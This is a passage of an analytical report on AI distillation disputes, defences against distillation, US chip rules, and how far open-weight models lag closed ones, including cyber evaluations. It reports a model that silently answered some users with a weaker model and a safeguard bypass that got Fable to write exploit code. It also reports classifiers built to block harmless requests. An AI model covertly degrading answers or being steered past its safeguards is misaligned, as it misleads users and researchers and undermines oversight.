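| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | 34 billion | Tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use and vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | 130 billion | Coding agents and tool use |

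DeepSeek got most of the press attention in 2025, but it accounted for less than 1% of these exchanges. Its estimated total was also smaller than the roughly 4 billion tokens DeepSeek had used to distill R1 into other models. MiniMax's share was much larger. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

Anthropic said it had identified the companies with high confidence from internet addresses, account data and technical infrastructure. It said some of the data matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and that it had traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers. It also said that the timing of MiniMax's campaign fitted the company's public product plans, and that in some cases other companies had seen the same activity on their own services. These are good reasons to take the accusation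 seriously, but Anthropic did not publish the records, so outsiders have to rely on its account.

### The larger campaigns of mid-2026

Anthropic's estimates of Alibaba's distillation grew quickly. In June, Anthropic told two senators that Alibaba had used about 25,000 fake accounts for 28.8 million exchanges with Claude since April, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba illicitly distilled its models* (2026). In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) put Alibaba's total for May to July at 151 million exchanges.

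| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Use of Claude, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Collected reasoning to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | Answered some Kimi customers with Claude and saved exchanges for training |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Did the same with some customers who used coding agents |
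| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | Cleaned up collected reasoning and graded answers |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Ran its own customers' saved sessions through Claude |

The totals cover different lengths of time. DeepSeek averaged about 860,000 exchanges a day, more than three times Moonshot's rate. Not every exchange was a training example, since some were customer requests that Moonshot or DeepSeek passed on to Claude and others were Zhipu's cleaning work. The counts are better evidence of how much these companies used Claude than of how much their models learned from it.

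Anthropic says that over ten days Moonshot sent it almost 300,000 requests from people who thought they were using Kimi. It says some of the requests contained passwords and confidential company data, and that it doesn't know whether Moonshot told its customers where their requests were going. If the accusation is right, this is a serious privacy problem, regardless of its effect on competition.

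Companies can also get Claude's answers without contacting Anthropic. Anthropic says that SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors and that MiniMax used a shell company to run a service that resold access to American models. Anthropic thinks MiniMax set up the service to collect users' exchanges with the models.

The US government increasingly took the companies' side. According to the think tank CNAS (2026), a White House memorandum of 23 April described deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns by foreign groups, mainly in China. In September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency named six Chinese developers, as Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) reported.

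In July the White House said Moonshot had improperly used Anthropic's Fable model to create Kimi K3, according to Semafor's *US says China's Moonshot stole from Anthropic*. That claim looks doubtful because Anthropic released Fable only in June and Moonshot released K3 in July, so Fable could have influenced only the last weeks of training. Anthropic's September report mostly describes Moonshot's traffic going to Opus, an older and weaker line of models. The only attempt to distill Fable that it describes in detail is Zhipu's.

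### Denials and the charge of double standards

None of the three companies accused in February had responded when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. In July, Moonshot denied that distillation explained K3's performance and said the performance came from original changes to the model's architecture. That is only a partial answer, because a company can improve its architecture and also train on a rival's outputs.

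China's commerce ministry said the American accusations had no factual or legal basis and applied double standards, since many American companies had distilled Chinese models. The ministry also threatened countermeasures, according to The News International's *China vs US tech rivalry escalates*. American companies have trained on Chinese models' outputs, as when Thinking Machines used data from Kimi K2.5 to train Inkling. But Moonshot had published K2.5's weights, whereas Anthropic does not sell Claude in China.

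Western critics accused closed developers of a different double standard, because these companies had also trained on other people's work without asking. PC Gamer's *Anthropic is loudly complaining about other companies using Claude* noted that a US ruling had treated Anthropic's training on copyrighted material as fair use, but that the company later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims that it had pirated authors' works.

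This is a strong objection to the idea that training on someone else's output is theft in itself. It doesn't excuse using stolen credit cards or sending customers' data to another company without telling them. Fortune (2026) asked where fraud ends and standard industry practice begins. Anthropic's answer depends on whether the company doing the distillation has permission and whether it conceals what it is doing. Anthropic calls distillation a legitimate method and uses it to make smaller versions of its own models.

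### How much of the progress distillation explains

Anthropic says Chinese developers' rapid advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. It has a commercial interest in this claim and also uses it to defend export controls on chips. If Chinese companies are keeping up by copying, their success doesn't show that the controls have failed.

Epoch AI more cautiously guesses that distillation reduces the computing power needed for training several-fold. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. If distillation made training three times as efficient, for example, a tenfold disadvantage would shrink to a little over threefold.

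There is little evidence for that guess. Distilling R1 into Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models gave a severalfold saving in pre-training compute on a graduate-level science test and a saving of hundreds of times or more on a mathematics test, which suggests that relying on either test alone would be misleading. Ai2's Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training. People preferred GPT-5 to the smaller GPT-5-mini only 56% of the time, though OpenAI's mini models are often worse at recalling facts.

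DeepSeek fine-tuned the smaller models on text that R1 had helped to write. Epoch AI wrongly says in a footnote that this example used R1's full probabilities. The example is more relevant to the dispute than the footnote implies, because API customers also get text.

Several people who follow model training closely think distillation's effect is overstated. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be*, accepts that a frontier model's outputs are a very efficient way to start teaching a model to reason, but denies that they are the main driver of Chinese progress. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today*, argues that Chinese developers couldn't afford to use a model like Fable as a teacher throughout reinforcement learning and wouldn't gain much if they did.

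Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects, offers another explanation. Reinforcement learning needs environments, which are simulated tasks with a way to score the result. Leading American companies pay enormous sums for new environments, and the companies trailing them, often Chinese, buy the same ones later at a steep discount. Epoch AI adds that developers can copy an idea once they know it works, as several did after o1, but doubts that this makes up for a tenfold gap either.

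Nobody has a good estimate of how much distillation contributed to the accused companies' models. To get one, a developer would have to train the same model twice, once with the rival's outputs and once without, and publish both results. None of the accused companies has done this. Anthropic can count exchanges with its models, but it can't see everything that was done with them afterwards. Researchers have compared the words that different models overuse, and the patterns could mean that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on Gemini's. Epoch AI isn't sure how much weight to give this evidence.

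The best recent evidence suggests that better defences against distillation delayed Z.ai (Zhipu) and Moonshot but did not stop them. Z.ai missed its November target for GLM-5.5, a model of about 3 trillion parameters, partly because of these defences, according to an unnamed source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Another source said the defences had slowed Moonshot too. But Z.ai still released GLM-5.4 in late November, and Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro the same month, although both may have collected useful data before the defences improved.

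### Hidden reasoning and weaker substitutes

OpenAI hid o1's raw reasoning from the start. According to Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Google at first showed Gemini's raw reasoning but quickly hid it, probably for fear of distillation. Outside researchers also lost access to it, and some prominent early work on reasoning had used it.

Anthropic now gives Claude users a summary of the model's reasoning and encrypts the original. When Chinese companies found ways to recover the hidden text, Anthropic made it harder to move that text between accounts or to edit the conversation that came before it.

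Banning accounts was not enough, because resellers could replace them. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with ordinary customers' requests. Anthropic therefore tries to identify the organisation behind a group of accounts and act against the whole group. It also makes some suspicious users prove their identity. By early April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information about distillation through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Fudan University.

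Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June with a different defence. When a classifier detects a distillation attempt, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, so the copier trains on a weaker model's answers. In the launch announcement, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Anthropic said it would tell users whenever this happened.

Users soon found that Anthropic had not been open about all of Claude Fable's safeguards. WinBuzzer's *Anthropic Makes Claude Fable Guardrails Visible After Apology* (2026) says the company had hidden its safeguards against distillation, but *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* says the silent one was a separate safeguard against "competitive use", mentioned only in the model's long technical document. The launch announcement supports the second account. Researchers objected that a model that secretly gave worse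 answers could distort their experiments. Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong trade-off" and promised to make the switch to Opus 4.8 visible.

The restrictions later covered more models and kinds of work. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* lists distillation checks for Opus 5 and 5.5. On Fable, Anthropic also blocks a narrow set of tasks involved in building frontier language models, such as designing AI chips and the infrastructure for training across many machines. This limits how far customers can use Claude to build a competitor, which goes beyond protecting Claude's outputs.

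Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks*, published on 12 October 2026, says new methods had cut the data that distillers collected by around 90 to 99 percent. According to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, this range refers to reasoning tokens, and Anthropic wrongly flags less than 0.1 percent of requests.

A 99% cut to Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would still leave about 1.5 million, nearly twice the 800,000 examples DeepSeek used to distill R1. A company catching up with a newer model may need more than that, and it can no longer collect fresh data so freely. But reducing stolen data by a given percentage doesn't necessarily reduce what a rival can learn by the same percentage. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* also notes that the figure comes from Anthropic's own measurements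 and that the company doesn't know how long the defences will hold.

Defences against distillation also burden legitimate customers. Since 24 September Anthropic has charged for some blocked requests even when Claude produces no answer, and several developers have had to change their software. Anthropic has also given up revenue by turning away trillions of tokens of traffic, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*.

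Copiers can also switch to other models. Zhipu gave up trying to copy Fable's cyber skills after Fable's safeguards got in the way, and turned to Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model because it thought their protections were weaker. The Business Times' source said Moonshot had begun distilling Google's and Meta's models as Anthropic's and OpenAI's became harder to use. One developer's defences therefore protect other developers only if they adopt similar ones.

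### The November 2026 chip rule

The US government added a second obstacle on 19 November. Export controls already restricted shipments of advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies could rent the same chips in other countries. Under the new rule, a supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre anywhere in the world that provides more than a set amount of computing power to a company based in China or certain other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule also applies to chips already installed abroad if their use changes.

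The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", or about 750 Nvidia H100 chips. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, which calculate about as fast as H100s. With 750 H800s, pre-training would have taken about five months instead of less than two. Newer flagship models need far more computing power than V3 did.

A restricted company can't avoid the rule by using a middleman. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says the rule covers customers who train models for a restricted company, and that it adds a licence requirement for chip shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Companies already renting out that much computing power have 90 days to get a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), so the full effect won't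 appear before February 2027.

The rule may also face a legal challenge. The Commerce Department had previously advised that export controls didn't cover renting out computing power, and had supported a bill to give it more authority (WilmerHale, *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026).

Moonshot is particularly exposed because it prefers to rent computing capacity abroad. The Business Times reported that if Moonshot loses that access completely, it expects the time between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more, which could delay Kimi K4 until around mid-2027. The company is looking for capacity in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers.

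The two obstacles make each other worse. Distillation lets a company do more with limited computing power, so a company that loses access to Claude's reasoning needs more chips just as they become harder to rent. Both measures mostly affect open-weight models because so many of the strongest ones are Chinese, though neither measure is aimed at open weights as such.

### Licensing distillation to American open-weight developers

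*America's Open-Model Paradox*, by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, proposes letting Western developers pay to train on American frontier models. Sequoia complains that Western companies now get some of these models' abilities only after Chinese developers allegedly extract them from the closed models and publish them in open-weight models, which Western companies then lawfully train on. It cites Inkling's use of Kimi as an example, and notes that OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms prohibit the equivalent use of GPT or Claude.

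The essay leaves open who would qualify, what they would pay, how far their access would lag the frontier and which abilities would stay off limits. The delay may be the hardest to set, because a closed developer would want it long enough to protect its sales, but if it is too long, open-weight developers will keep learning from Chinese models.

A licence could require safeguards that unauthorised copiers have no reason to add, such as filtering dangerous biology out of the transcripts. But it couldn't keep the results in America, because once a licensed developer published its weights, anyone could download them, including the Chinese companies Anthropic is trying to keep out. Anyone with the weights could then distill the model from its full output probabilities instead of from text.

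## How far behind and how much cheaper open-weight models are

The pressure that open-weight models put on closed ones depends on how soon they match them and how much less they cost. Researchers usually measure the delay like this:

lag = date the open model's weights came out − date a closed model first reached the same score

Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares it with closed models on an Artificial Analysis index that puts old and new models on one scale. Kimi scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached on 1 September, so the lag was 64 days. The lag then grew by a day each day, reaching 93 days on 3 December, because nobody published the weights of a stronger model. If Kimi's release is instead dated to the day API customers could first use it, the lag at release was only about 52 days.

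By the same method, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at release, DeepSeek-R1 130 days and Kimi K3 95 days. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 175 days behind when its weights came out on 1 December.

The figure for Llama is compatible with TIME's report that the same model took 16 months to match GPT-4, because the two lags are measured against different closed models. No open model had matched GPT-4 earlier, so its level of ability was available only in closed models for 16 months. When Llama reached that level, it also caught up with a closed model that was only 71 days old. The 71-day figure is more useful to a customer choosing between models, while a government that wants to know how long a new ability will be available only through an API needs the 16-month figure.

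### Estimates from October 2025 to December 2026

Epoch AI mainly measures models with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many tests. Its *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings, also includes narrower estimates, such as one based on photos of half-built IKEA furniture. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a version of the index limited to cybersecurity.

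Two government bodies have also estimated the gap. Britain's AISI gave models 70 short cyber tasks and several simulated networks to attack. In *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) looked for the closed models that GLM-5.2 most resembled. The table uses release dates to convert CAISI's matches into a lag in months.

| Published | Source and method | Domain | Lag |
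|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI, ECI | General | 3 months on average |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI, ECI for January to May | General | 4 months on average |
| July 2026 | AISI, short tasks and simulated networks | Cyber | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 for models of January to September 2025 |
| July 2026 | CAISI, GLM-5.2 matched with GPT-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI, GLM-5.2 matched with Claude Opus 4.6 | Cyber | About 4 months |
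| August 2026 | Cloutier and colleagues, four tests of agents | Coding, research and office work | 4.8 and 6 months |
| September 2026 | Mozilla, using METR's data on how long a task a model can complete | Long tasks | 4.4 months |
| September 2026 | Epoch AI, furniture photos | Spatial reasoning | About 7 months |
| October 2026 | Barry, cyber version of the ECI, for GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |
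| December 2026 | Raschka, Artificial Analysis index, for Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 64 days at release |

Most estimates for 2026 put open-weight models two to seven months behind the frontier, but they show no clear trend. Epoch AI's estimate of the general lag rose by a month, while AISI's estimate of the cyber lag fell. CAISI found GLM-5.2 closer to the frontier on cyber than overall, whereas Epoch AI's figures suggest open models are further behind on cyber.

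Evaluators disagree even about a single model. CAISI's parent agency put GLM-5.3 about four months behind leading US systems on cyber, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. That is two or three months less than Barry found. Since two careful evaluators can differ by that much, the rise from three months to four that Epoch AI reports seems like weak evidence that the gap is growing.

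Epoch AI's error margins also show that a lag quoted to the day for one model is far less exact than it looks. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, has an ECI of 151.6, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which is five months older, has 153.5. The margin on Kimi's score runs from 148.4 to 159.3. At the bottom of that range, Kimi would be more than eight months behind, since GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. At the top, it would have beaten every closed model on general sale that day. The true uncertainty is probably smaller, because the models were scored on many of the same tests and so share some of the error. An average over several models is also steadier.

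A gap in points also doesn't translate neatly into months. The average gap in May 2026 was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Yet the corresponding lag was four months, because closed models improve in jumps and the first one to pass an open model's score often passes it by several points.

### Why the estimates differ

Estimates of how quickly open models catch up depend on which closed model they are measured against. Cloutier and colleagues divide recent history into eras and conclude that the catch-up time halves with each one. In the reasoning era, DeepSeek's updated R1 took 8.5 months to match o1-preview. They start the era of agents with Claude Opus 4.5, which Kimi K2.6 overtook in 4.8 months. But OpenAI released GPT-5.2 only 17 days after Opus 4.5, and it scored higher on Cloutier and colleagues' own tests.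 GLM-5.2 took six months to pass GPT-5.2. If the era of agents is measured from GPT-5.2 instead, the catch-up time fell by less than a third between the two eras.

The choice of tests matters as much. Raschka counts the original R1 as level with closed models from 130 days earlier, but R1 scored 12 points below o1 on the tests chosen by Cloutier and colleagues. Kimi K3 also scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on their tests, but they kept using Fable for their daily work, partly because of the software Anthropic has built around it and partly because they don't think benchmarks reflect real work well.

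Mozilla's breakdown shows that Kimi K3's performance is uneven across tasks. It came first on a leaderboard for building web pages and was half a point behind OpenAI's Sol on work in a computer terminal. On professional tasks it trailed Fable 5 by 92 Elo points, which means judges would prefer Fable's work in about 63% of head-to-head comparisons. Vendors ran most of these tests themselves. The widest gap Mozilla lists is between Gemini 3.1 Pro and another open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. When asked to find several facts in a text of a million tokens, Gemini scored 89% and DeepSeek 41%.

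Distillation may explain some of this unevenness. Anthropic says the Chinese companies it accuses of distilling its models mostly collected examples of reasoning, coding and tool use, so open models should catch up fastest on tests of those skills. Cyber skills are harder to copy because closed models refuse or divert many of the requests. That would fit the longer lag Epoch AI found on cyber, but not the shorter lag CAISI found for GLM-5.2, and nobody has tested the idea directly.

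A developer can also use a closed model long before anyone else can. Cloutier and colleagues suppose, for the sake of argument, that Anthropic finished training Mythos, a restricted model in the same class as Fable, in mid-February. Anthropic would then have had those abilities 114 days before it released Fable 5, and Ergo's lag would be 289 days instead of 175. The extra time doesn't affect customers, but it matters when estimating how far ahead Anthropic's own researchers are. Open developers hold models back too, though the known delays are shorter. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights, for example, came out 12 days after its API launch.

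Changes to a test can also widen the measured gap. In September, the best open model was three points behind the closed leader on Artificial Analysis's main index. By late November, Kimi K3.1 Pro had 47 points and Claude Fable 5.2 had 65, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Between those dates, the closed developers had released stronger models, but Artificial Analysis had also added tests on which Chinese models do worse, including one that penalises made-up answers, so not all of the wider gap is lost ground. The article also forecasts that the lag could reach nine months because of the new chip rules and the defences against distillation, but the fixed-scale index that Raschka used did not show anything like that in early December.

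### Public and private tests

Developers can train on public test questions, deliberately or by accident, so scores on those questions may overstate a model's ability. A 2026 comparison of 17 benchmarks found that open models trailed closed ones by roughly 8 to 10 months on benchmarks with private questions and 4 to 6 months on those with public questions. However, some of the private tests weren't completely private, and testers who want to keep their questions secret often run open models through outside hosts, where a faulty installation can lower the score.

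CAISI avoided the hosting problem by running GLM-5.2 on its own servers and checking that it could reproduce two of Z.ai's published results. It tested software skills with two benchmarks. SWE-Bench Verified is a public set of 489 real problems from well-known code projects, whose solutions are online. PortBench is an unpublished CAISI test in which a model rewrites a command-line tool in a different programming language.

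| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified (public) | 75.3% | 87.1% | 81.0% | 89.6% |
| PortBench (private) | 41.7% | 60.7% | 78.0% | 80.1% |

GLM-5.2 trailed GPT-5.5 by 6 points on the public test and 36 on the private one. It trailed Opus 4.8 by 12 points on the public test and 19 on the private one. DeepSeek V4-Pro scored about the same as GLM-5.2 on both tests, so the wider gap on the private test isn't unique to Z.ai.

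Percentage points can mislead because each extra point is harder to gain near the top of a test. Comparing odds (the success rate divided by the failure rate) partly corrects for this. GPT-5.5's odds were still much further above GLM-5.2's on PortBench (5 times as high) than on SWE-Bench (1.4 times). But Opus 4.8's odds were about 2.2 times GLM-5.2's on both tests, so the size of the private-test effect depends heavily on which closed model is compared. The two tests measure slightly different skills, so GPT-5.5 may just be unusually good at translating code.

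GLM-5.2 provides better evidence that public benchmark scores overstate open models' capability. Z.ai placed its model between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on standard coding benchmarks, but on PortBench, CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly worse than Opus 4.6, which is older than both.

Some public tests have also become too easy to show any gap. On three sets of advanced high-school mathematics problems, every model in CAISI's results scored 95% or more. GLM-5.2 did so with a special prompt from Z.ai, and its scores were 5% to 10% lower without it.

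### Kimi K3 against the closed frontier

Kimi K3 shows how little a model's overall lag can reveal about one skill. UK AISI and US CAISI tested it together in July, before Moonshot released the weights, and published the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

One test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network with about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Given 100 million tokens per attempt, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most cyber-capable US models.

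The other test, ExploitBench, uses 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. A model earns partial credit for stages such as crashing the program, short of a full exploit that lets the attacker run any code they like. Kimi K3 scored 32% overall, ahead of GLM-5.2's 24%, but it produced no full exploits, while the most capable closed models produced about 20 on average. Kimi K3 may still be capable of a full exploit, but zero out of 41 would be unlikely if its true success rate were above about 7%.

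So Kimi K3, which Raschka puts about three months behind overall, never did what the best closed models did about half the time. The institutes did not estimate how far behind it is in cyber capability from this result. Its score on their combined cyber scale had a wide margin of error because it came from ExploitBench alone. They also ran the closed models with their outer safeguards switched off, so the comparison measures the models' capabilities rather than what an ordinary customer could get from them.

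UK AISI and CAISI report that Kimi K3 finished all 32 steps of the network attack in one of its ten attempts, which its average score does not show. The two best closed models did so in six and seven attempts out of ten. If Kimi K3's true success rate is one in ten, and each attempt is independent, an attacker would need 22 attempts for a 90% chance of at least one success. This estimate is rough, because one success in ten is consistent with a true rate anywhere from well under 1% to about 45%. Repeated attempts would also be riskier on a real network, because the simulation had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. But where a failed attempt costs an attacker only the price of the tokens, a cheap model that sometimes succeeds may be good enough.

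### What open models cost

AISI calculated the cost of its cyber tests from the developers' advertised prices.

| What AISI priced | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| One 100-million-token network attack | $85 (Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6) | $46 (GLM-5.2) |
| The same | $85 (Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6) | $1.19 (DeepSeek V4-Pro) |
| One short task | $15.17 (Claude Opus 4.6) | $6.12 (GLM-5.2) |
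| One short task | $12.50 (Claude Opus 4.5) | $0.28 (DeepSeek V4-Pro) |

The figures for short tasks cover only tasks that both models solved every time, so they fairly compare the cost of easy work but leave out tasks the cheaper model would have failed. One network attack run with Opus costs as much as about 71 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. However, V4-Pro didn't get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, a mid-range model seven months older, and more attempts may not help if it keeps getting stuck at the same point.

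Models can complete much longer tasks when given more tokens per attempt. Lyptus Research measured cyber tasks by how long they would take a human. GPT-5.3 Codex could complete tasks of about 3.1 hours with two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The same study found that open models were 5.7 months behind closed ones. Tests like these usually give every model the same number of tokens. If they gave every model the same amount of money instead, the cheaper open models could use more tokens, and some of the lag might disappear.

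Open models are cheap partly because the companies that host them don't have to recover the cost of training. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* explains that competition among these hosts pushes the price towards the cost of computing. Customers can run models on their own hardware instead, but they usually have to accept a weaker model. Mozilla found that the best model that runs on a single server scored 10 points below the top of Artificial Analysis's index, and the best one that runs on a single graphics processor scored 23 points below.

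The discount at the top of the market has shrunk. In January 2025, R1's output tokens cost less than 4% of what OpenAI charged for o1's. By Mozilla's count, the best open model in September 2026 cost 60% as much as the closed leader and 30% as much as Claude Fable 5, which was two points ahead of the open model. DeepSeek raised its output prices on 16 August by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6, which Mozilla calls the first increase in an open developer's list prices. Even if the whole cost of AISI's $1.19 run rose by a factor of 4.6, the run would cost only about $5.50.

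### Who gets the work and the money

By July 2026, open models were doing about a third of the world's AI work but collecting about 4% of the money, according to *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* (Krikorian, 2026). Taken literally, those shares mean that closed models earned about 12 times as much per unit of work. That gap is much larger than the price gap between the best open and closed models, probably because much open use involves small, cheap models. People who run a model on their own machines also pay no access fees.

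Krikorian is chief technology officer of Mozilla, which campaigns for open AI, but the low revenue share does not make open models look good. He thinks closed companies keep customers through the software around the model, which stores customers' data and connects to their other tools. That software is not easy to replace, even if the model is.

Usage figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many companies' models, favour open models even more. In August 2026, eight of its ten most-used models by tokens had open weights, and seven of those were Chinese. DeepSeek overtook Google in weekly requests on 3 August, after Google had led for 51 weeks. But Mozilla notes that the data cover only traffic through OpenRouter. They leave out ChatGPT users and companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, and customers who want to switch between models are more likely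 to use such a service.

Other evidence suggests that the volume is real. Cloutier and colleagues report that Fireworks, a company that hosts open models, was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day by August. They compare this with OpenAI's API, which had handled half as much at the end of March, although OpenAI's volume may have grown by August.

### Did closed developers cut their prices?

The 2026 evidence suggests that closed developers mostly held the prices of their strongest models. When AISI calculated its costs in July, DeepSeek V4-Pro had been available for about three months and matched Claude Opus 4.5 on short cyber tasks. A run of the same length still cost about 70 times as much on Opus 4.5, which was no cheaper than its successor. Fable 5 also cost more than three times as much as an open model that scored nearly as well.

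Anthropic had little reason to cut prices while customers kept paying them. Its revenue grew rapidly even as open models became good enough for much of the same coding work. For a programmer whose time is expensive, a model that fails less often can be worth paying several times more per token for.

According to Mozilla's figures, the cheapest model as good as GPT-4 cost about 60 times less in 2026 than 45 months earlier, with the price halving roughly every seven and a half months. Open models very likely contributed, since a closed developer can't charge much for something that several hosts sell at cost. But better chips, more efficient designs and small closed models also lowered prices, and Mozilla's figures track only the lowest price, not the reasons for each cut.

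Closed developers may also compete in ways that list prices don't show. Cloutier and colleagues mention companies giving subscribers "usage resets", which let them continue after using up their allowance. They also calculate that OpenAI and Anthropic together released a model every 51 days on average in the era of agents, compared with every 120 days in the reasoning era. Frequent releases let a company keep charging a high price for its newest model while open models catch up with the previous one. But the two companies were also competing with each other, so they would have had a reason to speed up even without open-weight models.

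## Restricted closed models and their open rivals, April to early August 2026

Closed developers mostly held their prices in 2026, but they withheld some abilities from the general public. In early April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it describes as the first model able to build sophisticated software exploits from start to finish without human help. Anthropic gave access only to selected organisations that protect important software, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) explain in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the company expected other models to gain the same ability and wanted to give defenders a head start.

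A head start helps defenders only if they fix the flaws they find. By 22 May the Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000. According to Aspen Digital, a programme of the Aspen Institute, Anthropic had also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects and told maintainers about roughly 530 serious flaws, and the maintainers had fixed 75 of them. Several maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Open-weight models were only four to seven months behind on AISI's cyber tests, so the maintainers had little time.

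### Fable 5 and the order of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released a newer model under two names. Mythos 5 went to a small number of Glasswing partners. Anyone could buy access to Fable 5, which was the same model with much stricter safeguards. Its classifiers deliberately block some requests that are probably harmless, so that harmful ones are less likely to get through. Anthropic later published the four categories it uses.

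| Category | Examples | Intended response |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, malware, servers for controlling hacked machines | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | Block until Anthropic can better verify who is asking |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
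| Benign | Debugging, log analysis, incident response, taking malware apart to study it | Allow; a block is probably a mistake |

At 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June, three days after the launch, Anthropic received an order from the US government. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that an official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent it. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes an export control directive that suspended access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic employees. The directive did not cover Americans, but Anthropic cut them off too because it had no reliable way to check customers' nationality immediately.

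The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces it to Amazon researchers, who had found a way to make Fable identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and all eight models it tested, including the small and cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code.

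Kimi K2.7 is an open-weight model, so foreigners could get this ability without using Anthropic's models. This is the marginal-risk argument that open developers usually make, and it is persuasive for these flaws. But it relies on Anthropic's own tests, and officials had at first given the company only verbal evidence. Outsiders can't tell whether the government was worried about these flaws or about what else the method might unlock.

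The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after 19 days. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged more harmless coding and debugging. The company also promised the government early access to new models, along with staff and computing power for joint research.

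The Commerce Department stopped requiring a licence once Anthropic had made several security promises, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5", in a post quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The word "approve" is surprising because the executive order President Trump had signed on 2 June provided only for voluntary reviews.

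### Whether GLM-5.2 was a response to the order

Z.ai gave GLM-5.2 to its coding subscribers on 13 June and published the weights on 16 June (Willison, 2026, *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*). Anthropic received the order at 5:21 am Beijing time on 13 June, so Z.ai could have read the news before announcing GLM-5.2.

The model itself can't have been developed in response, because nobody trains and tests a 753-billion-parameter model in a day. Z.ai had already released GLM-5 and GLM-5.1, so a successor was due at some point.

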